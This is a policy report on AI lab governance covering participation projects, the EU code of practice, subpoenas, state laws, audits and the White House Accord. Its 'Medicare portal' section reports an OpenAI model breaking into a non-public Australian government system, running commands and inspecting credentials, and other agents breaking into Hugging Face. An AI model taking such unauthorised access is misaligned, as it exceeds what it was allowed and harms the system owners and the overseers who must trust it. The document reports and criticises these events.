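The paper proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow established rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect them from losing their accounts. This matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court. A university or other trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

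Criminals could pose as researchers. Advance approval by an independent body reduces that risk, though it could exclude people without academic connections. An appeals process is open to everyone, but it helps only after the company has interrupted the work. Companies could offer both without revealing trade secrets or giving anyone an unreleased model.

Bommasani and colleagues took up the idea of a safe harbour in their 2025 recommendations for California. Some bounty programmes already offer limited protection, but a general safe harbour would let researchers choose what to study. Meta's programme, for example, covers researchers who act in good faith and follow all its rules, but those rules restrict AI research to privacy and security.

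## Civil society and public participation

Labs can ask the public how AI should behave, even though most people will never test an AI model or report a fault in one. In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues investigated whether labs were doing this. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three outside experts. Their employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, takes no money from technology companies.

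Nearly all the practitioners approved of public participation, but few could describe examples from their own work. They most often mentioned asking outsiders for feedback on a product, and those outsiders were usually subject experts rather than members of the public. Practitioners said that participation took time and money before it produced anything, and that few AI developers had the skills for it. Nobody in their companies was clearly responsible for it, and the people who took it on got little credit. Publishing the methods could also reveal commercial information or attract bad publicity.

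Some practitioners worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others found it hard to hold a useful discussion about general-purpose systems, because people could not tell how such a system would affect them.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and those who accepted tended to be already interested in participation. Even they knew of few examples, so the practice was probably rare. The interviews are now dated, because ChatGPT came out halfway through them and most of the labs' own projects came later. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. *Big Tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, compares the projects' purposes,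 designs and outcomes.

### What labs have asked the public

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). It did not intend the results to bind the company, at least at first. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the winners.

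OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the funded teams saw opinions change often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team looked for rules that political opponents could accept, and each of its American guidelines won the support of more than 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Yet every session included a few people who strongly objected to any limits on which questions an AI assistant could answer, and a majority vote overruled them. OpenAI promised to set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models, but described no change it had already made.

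OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the answers.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the Spec. The model may therefore have favoured popular answers whatever the Spec required, which makes the agreement weaker support for the Spec.

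Participants disagreed with the Spec most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes and, after internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated the guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political messages and erotica. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants. It also said it would be less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

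Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. Participants voted on each other's proposed rules and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

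Software sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. A statement with 90 percent support in both groups would score 0.81. One with 98 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other would score 0.59, even if the first group was much larger. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 to get as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution had, which was 95.

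*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the approach promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. But it protects only the groups the software identifies. If 5 percent of each group opposed a rule and everyone else agreed, the rule would score 0.90 and pass easily.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles, so the public may have approved rules that the model often ignored. Both models were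 experimental, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that one principle in Claude 3's constitution, on respect for disability rights, came from this research.

Among AI developers, Meta runs the largest series of public participation projects, its Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants receive briefing materials, discuss proposals in groups of eight to ten, question experts and answer a survey before and after. Meta chooses the topics and says the results inform its products and policies.

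In November 2025, one forum considered AI glasses. Afterward, 85.5 percent of the 319 American participants wanted to control when the glasses processed their surroundings and to have them record only on command, up from 72.5 percent beforehand, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). Support for having no rules about using the glasses in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. These answers are specific enough for outsiders to compare with the next glasses Meta sells.

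The forums also improve participants' views of AI. The share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Better information may explain the rise, but the rise also benefits the company that pays for the forums, so it matters who writes the materials. An advisory committee vetted the materials for the glasses forum and provided many of the experts. Such advisers can prevent a company from slanting the discussion, but they have no power over what it does with the answers.

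Meta has promised to publish updates on the forums' effects. Its March 2026 overview named one product change, a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and helps their creators mute it. The change came from a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, before Meta held any forums on generative AI.

| Project | Participants | Method | What participants could decide | Reported effect on a deployed model or policy |
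|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs (2023–24) | Varied between ten teams | Grants to test different methods | Nothing binding | None in OpenAI's 2024 account |
| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranking prepared answers | Nothing binding; OpenAI decided | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 in the US | Proposing rules and voting on them | Much of a test model's constitution | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
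| Meta, generative AI (2023) | 1,545 in four countries | Discussion and surveys | Nothing binding | None in Meta's overview |
| Meta, generative AI (2024) | 887 in five countries | Discussion and surveys | Nothing binding | None in Meta's overview |
| Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and others, AI agents (2025) | 503 in India and the US | Discussion and surveys | Nothing binding | None in Meta's overview |
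| Meta, wearables (2025) | 550 in India and the US | Discussion and surveys | Nothing binding | Not known |

The evidence on other labs is much thinner. Groves and colleagues mention a citizens' jury on algorithmic decisions that Google DeepMind held with the Royal Society of Arts, but it predates today's chatbots. Malkin and Alnemr did not include xAI in their comparison of companies' projects. The Collective Intelligence Project claims in *Democracy and AI* that Meta, Cohere and the British and American testing institutes used its worldwide public dialogues to help decide what to evaluate. That would be real influence, but the organisation is describing its own success, and confirmation from the institutes would be more convincing.

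### Consultation without power

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned that companies could use exercises like these for "participation-washing", in which involving people makes a project look legitimate without giving them any power over it. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training data participate through work, often without recognition, while those who answer a company's survey are consulted on a project that the company controls. Participation as justice has to be genuine and long term.

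By that standard, every project in the table was consultation, though Anthropic's participants also did some of the work. This arrangement resembles the middle of Arnstein's ladder, where people can speak but officials decide. The choice of questions matters too. OpenAI asked people which answer they preferred, and Meta asked how AI agents should interact with users. Neither asked whether the company should release the product, a question critics often most want to discuss.

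Limited input can still improve decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) describes how American corporations began involving office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. This improved the products, though it was very unlikely to give the workers more power. The lower bias of Anthropic's test model is a similar benefit. An OpenAI researcher who read participants' comments concluded that they would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the company's automated analysis had missed. Noticing those signs would matter more to a user in distress than whether the participants had a vote.

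This reply works best when a company has overlooked something and is happy to fix it, and is much weaker when the public wants something that would cost the company money. Companies could give participants more influence at little cost by answering each recommendation publicly, just as the duty to respond would require labs to answer evaluators' findings. OpenAI came closest to this by publishing its data and explaining why it rejected some recommendations.

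### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

Civil society groups can have more influence when a government writes the rules, if they get a fair hearing. The European Union's AI Act called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it from September 2024, and some 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, Euronews (2025) reported.

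Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. They concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting process, had more access to it and had weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

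Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, added that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. In June the two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They alleged that consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

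Opponents of the draft, by contrast, thought the process favored civil society. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that members of civil society led the working groups and that the code risked imposing excessive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules. The paper seems to have counted the expert chairs as members of civil society.

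Both accounts could be largely true, since experts could control the text while companies had more chances to persuade them. Some separate meetings with developers are reasonable, because the code applies to them and they know which requirements are practical. Privileged access near the end of drafting is harder to justify, because other participants have little time to respond.

The campaign groups also have stronger evidence of companies' access to drafters than of the effects of that access. A drafter may drop a rule because of pressure from a company or because the company's objection was correct. Comparing each draft with the companies' requests and the drafters' reasons for each change would help show which happened.

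### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety non-profit with three staff. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that one was addressed to the organisation and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

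Calvin, of Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoena papers as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. OpenAI also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that Encode supported, and on the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that Calvin wondered what that had to do with Musk. He considered the subpoenas an attempt at intimidation.

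Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand. It covered the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners. Johnston said he would happily have answered if simply asked whether Musk funded him. At least seven non-profits reported receiving subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the lawsuit, according to Particle News' summary of press reports, *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

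Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know whether its critics had coordinated with him and who had paid for their campaigns. He described having a sheriff deliver subpoenas as standard procedure and pointed out that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

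OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, especially after Encode took a side in the case, but that reason does not explain very well why its demands were so broad. The company could have tested its theory by asking about funding and contacts with Musk, without asking about a group's dealings with lawmakers and reporters.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas put a heavy burden on small organisations. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Some groups said insurers had refused to cover them. Encode and The Midas Project went public anyway, but others may have decided to keep quiet without anyone knowing.

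Less than a year later, Encode helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI endorsed. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, signed it. People inside a lab can evidently work with a group that the company's lawyers have treated as an opponent. This gave Encode access to senior staff, which most participants in the EU process never had.

But Encode was asking for different things in the two situations. In 2025 it supported a binding state law and argued against OpenAI in court. The 2026 statement required nothing of any company, so OpenAI could endorse it without giving anything up.

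## How labs have dealt with lawmakers and regulators

The labs' positions on binding laws are better evidence of how much oversight they will accept than endorsements like that one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared these positions in its Summer 2026 index.

### Positions on laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. In California, SB 1047 would have required outside evaluations and incident reports, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, the following year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have since become law.

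| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, during drafting | None found | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed treating general-purpose models as "high-risk" | Lobbied against strict duties | None found |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed one chapter |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Concerns, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk supported it |
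| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | None found | Trade association opposed | None found | None found |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None found | None found | Industry groups opposed | Industry groups opposed | None found |
| SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade association opposed | Trade association opposed | None found |
| Preemption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Wanted federal leadership | Supported | None found |

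OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024 it argued that the requirements in California's SB 1047, including third-party evaluations and incident reporting, would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Two years later it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits and incident reports. But SB 315's audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether each model is safe. California and New York had passed similar laws by then, so the Illinois bill added fewer new costs.

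The endorsement also fits OpenAI's earlier complaint about inconsistent rules. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal and global ones, because "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. FLI records no public stance from OpenAI on SB 53, and OpenAI denies having opposed the bill, but lawmakers could reasonably have read the letter as a request to regulate less.

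Anthropic opposed federal preemption in 2025, then said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer a federal law to separate state ones. FLI considers this a departure from Anthropic's earlier position. But a company can want a national law and still object to removing state laws before one exists, as Anthropic did in its 2026 framework.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 themselves but have often left later opposition to industry groups. TechNet, which represents Google, argued that SB 53 was too broad and that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both companies belong, opposed SB 315. According to FLI, Meta opposed the RAISE Act through this association and two other groups. An association's letter does not prove what any one member wants, but Google and Meta could have distanced themselves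 from these letters, and FLI records no case in which either did.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories of the EU code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* reports that Meta declined to sign. The article also corrects FLI's finding that xAI had taken no public stance on the AI Act. When xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter, it said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

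Some Chinese labs influence rules by helping to write technical standards. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. FLI notes that the standard DeepSeek worked on does not mention frontier risks.

### Political spending

Labs and their founders also spend money on elections. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz co-founded Leading the Future, which opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements. Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. By May 2026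 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI regulation.

Leading the Future has raised more than six times what Anthropic donated, enough to fund the American testing centre for over twelve years. These figures do not cover the November elections, and both groups probably spent more before then.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave its own money, so its donation is better evidence of company policy than Brockman's involvement is of OpenAI's. But politicians who know that Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped set up a well-funded group may not distinguish between him and the company when they vote on a bill that affects OpenAI.

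OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 does not directly contradict the aims of Leading the Future, a group linked to one of the company's founders. The Illinois law does not require testing before release or let victims sue, so OpenAI could support it while the group campaigned against stronger laws.

### How regulators come to depend on companies

Regulatory capture can serve the regulated industry or any other special interest at the public's expense, according to *Brainrot* (2026). It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an official who hears mostly from companies may come to see a problem as they do.

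*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture by industry because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms control most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask for help, but the dominant companies that supply it have a stake in the outcome. A lab's engineer who tells a committee that a proposed test is impractical may be right, but the committee may have no good way to check.

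Access adds to this advantage, because a big company can send staff to every consultation and request private meetings, while a small campaign group may have nobody free to attend. The campaigners complained about this, among other things, in the drafting of the EU code.

Companies can also influence which problems officials think about. *Brainrot* argues that the concentration of generative AI in a few companies affects how society understands AI safety. It describes deskilling and addiction as overlooked risks. Both can result from ordinary use of a successful product, so its maker has little commercial reason to raise them. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition is useful for preventing disasters, but a company could comply fully with the law while its chatbot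 harmed users individually.

Excluding labs from the discussion would not prevent regulatory capture, and it could easily lead to rules that don't work, because labs know how they train their newest models and which safeguards have already failed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies could also capture a regulator, seeking rules that protect them from competition with AI. The paper uses this as an argument against a centralised government regulator, but private overseers would also need the labs' knowledge and might depend on their fees.

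A better remedy is for governments to hire their own experts and gain the power to demand records, so that they can use what companies tell them without taking it on trust. Australia's experience with OpenAI in 2026 shows what can happen when a government has to wait for a company to come forward.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model in an internal training and testing environment to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own.

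The system was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had seen medical records or data about individual patients.

The main events were:

- *18 June.* The model accessed non-public Medicare statistics.
- *July.* Other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to review earlier training incidents.
- *August.* OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during that review.
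- *10 September.* OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- *Late September.* Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations General Assembly about the breach.
- *6 October.* OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

The email arrived 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for much of that time, but it still waited at least ten days after finding out, and perhaps as many as 40, depending on when in August that was. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. The agency responsible for the portal therefore relied on OpenAI, whose model had broken into it, to disclose the breach.

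Kwon said OpenAI had not contacted ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). That plausibly explains the first email but doesn't justify the delay, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning immediately and added details later. Kwon conceded this and said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it did not fully understand what had happened. It had already told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

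OpenAI also introduced real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. By the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The review cost over $500,000 a day, so about every 20 days OpenAI spent as much as the American testing centre's annual allocation. This work may prevent further harm, but Australian officials still had to rely on OpenAI to search for other breaches.

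Albanese's public disclosure probably made OpenAI more forthcoming, but Sam Altman declined to attend the hearing and sent Kwon instead. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

Australia was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it. This was a change from the company's position on SB 1047, which it had opposed, listing the bill's incident reports among its objections. Compulsory reporting would burden OpenAI less now, because it had already promised to report such breaches voluntarily and its competitors would have to do the same.

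### What incident reporting laws would have covered

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of critical safety incidents, according to DLA Piper (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two laws take effect in January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later.

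The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

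OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour deadline in the Medicare case, but the deadline probably would not have applied. The Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

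In the Medicare case, a model broke into a government system without injuring anyone or, as far as press accounts show, deceiving OpenAI. The report would also have gone to officials in Illinois rather than to Services Australia. Companies that want to prevent such delays therefore need a duty to inform the victim, even when the harm is far less than catastrophic.

The public would learn little from Illinois' incident reports, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, although officials must publish anonymised information about them each year from 2029. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal dangers in models that a company never plans to release, such as the prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack.

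Europe's rules are closer to what the Medicare case required. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The rules therefore cover breaches that hurt nobody, though the developer still has to decide whether a breach is serious.

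Employees may notice problems that a company does not report. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give employees monthly updates on their complaints, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini.

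### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. A company that refuses to sign the code has to show that it complies in some other way and does not get the legal certainty that signatories receive, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. This gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate than the White House and Seoul commitments did.

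According to interface, a European policy organisation, the most contentious issue during the drafting was probably whether the code should require outside assessment before a model's release. The organisation supported the requirement despite mounting industry opposition, and the final code includes it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. They can skip this if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

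Both exceptions are sensible in principle. A small update may not need a completely new assessment, and good evaluators are scarce. But companies could end up using the second exception routinely if they approach evaluators late or offer poor terms. The AI Office could prevent this by asking when a company first contacted evaluators and what it offered them.

Under the code, evaluators should receive adequate access. This can include versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its activations, and its gradients, which show how changes to the model's weights would affect its outputs. Labs described less access than this to FLI in 2026, so the code may require considerably more than current practice, depending on how strictly the AI Office interprets "adequate".

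Developers must send the AI Office a report on a model before placing it on the market. The report should cover external evaluations as well as the company's own analysis, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The timing is a clear advantage over an annual audit, because the regulator learns about problems before customers start using the model.

### Annual audits in Illinois

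SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. It is the first American state law to require regular independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. A company that reaches the threshold later has 90 days to comply.

Under the Act, neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have access to experts in frontier AI safety. The ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the company, but because the Act does not define "financial interest", it may not exclude one that does other business with the company, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The company also chooses its own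 auditor and could replace a strict one the following year.

The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can require confidentiality, restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on company premises. These precautions protect secrets and need not prevent a thorough audit, but a ban on notes would make a long technical document very hard to assess.

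Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless doing so would reveal the secret. The auditor has no separate right to publish, so readers depend on the company to redact honestly.

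State officials also receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper points out that the Act gives them no explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. But under the current wording, a private auditor hired by the company could see evidence that the state has no clear right to demand. Lawmakers could fix this by giving the attorney general an explicit right to the full report.

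The audit's main weakness is its scope. The auditor checks whether the company substantially complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework and disclosures. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not set a minimum number of outside tests. A company could write an undemanding framework, follow it carefully and receive a good report. The auditor can still examine the company's internal controls and recommend better procedures, and would notice if the company had ignored its own promises.

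The Act does not require companies to respond publicly to the auditor's recommendations, but a company that breaks its rules can face a penalty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million, depending on the violation. The larger amount is 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold and a much smaller share of what the leading labs earn. A published finding that a lab had misled the public might worry its investors and customers more than the penalty would.

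### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The one-page document describes four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
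- An internal team would check that the controls worked and fix any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection worked properly.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The Accord is more ambitious than SB 315 in one respect, because its outside assessors would check whether safeguards work rather than whether the company complied with its framework. But it creates no legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both claim to meet it with the very different evaluator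 agreements they made that autumn.

| | EU code of practice | Illinois' SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A voluntary way to meet compulsory duties | Compulsory | None |
| What outsiders assess | A model's systemic risks | Compliance with rules on the framework and disclosures | Whether safeguards work |
| Who chooses the outsiders | The company | The company | The company |
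| Who receives the findings | The AI Office, before release | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the Accord for having a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance services, so stricter rules about auditors could bring it business. Her question is still a good one, because in all three arrangements the AI developer chooses who examines it. California has begun to address this with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

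The signatories also promised to meet regularly and set standards. This may help them agree on what a competent audit involves, but plaintiffs have already filed competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legislators could reduce that legal risk and make the standards enforceable by writing them into law. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time".

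As of late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. A federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Its members are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

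Illinois' SB 315 lets developers comply by following federal requirements instead, if those are at least substantially equivalent on incident reports and independent audits. A federal law that met this standard would spare companies from following two sets of rules without replacing Illinois' law. This addresses much of the labs' complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and it keeps Illinois' protections in place until such a federal law exists. The Accord would probably not qualify, because its four layers do not include incident reporting.
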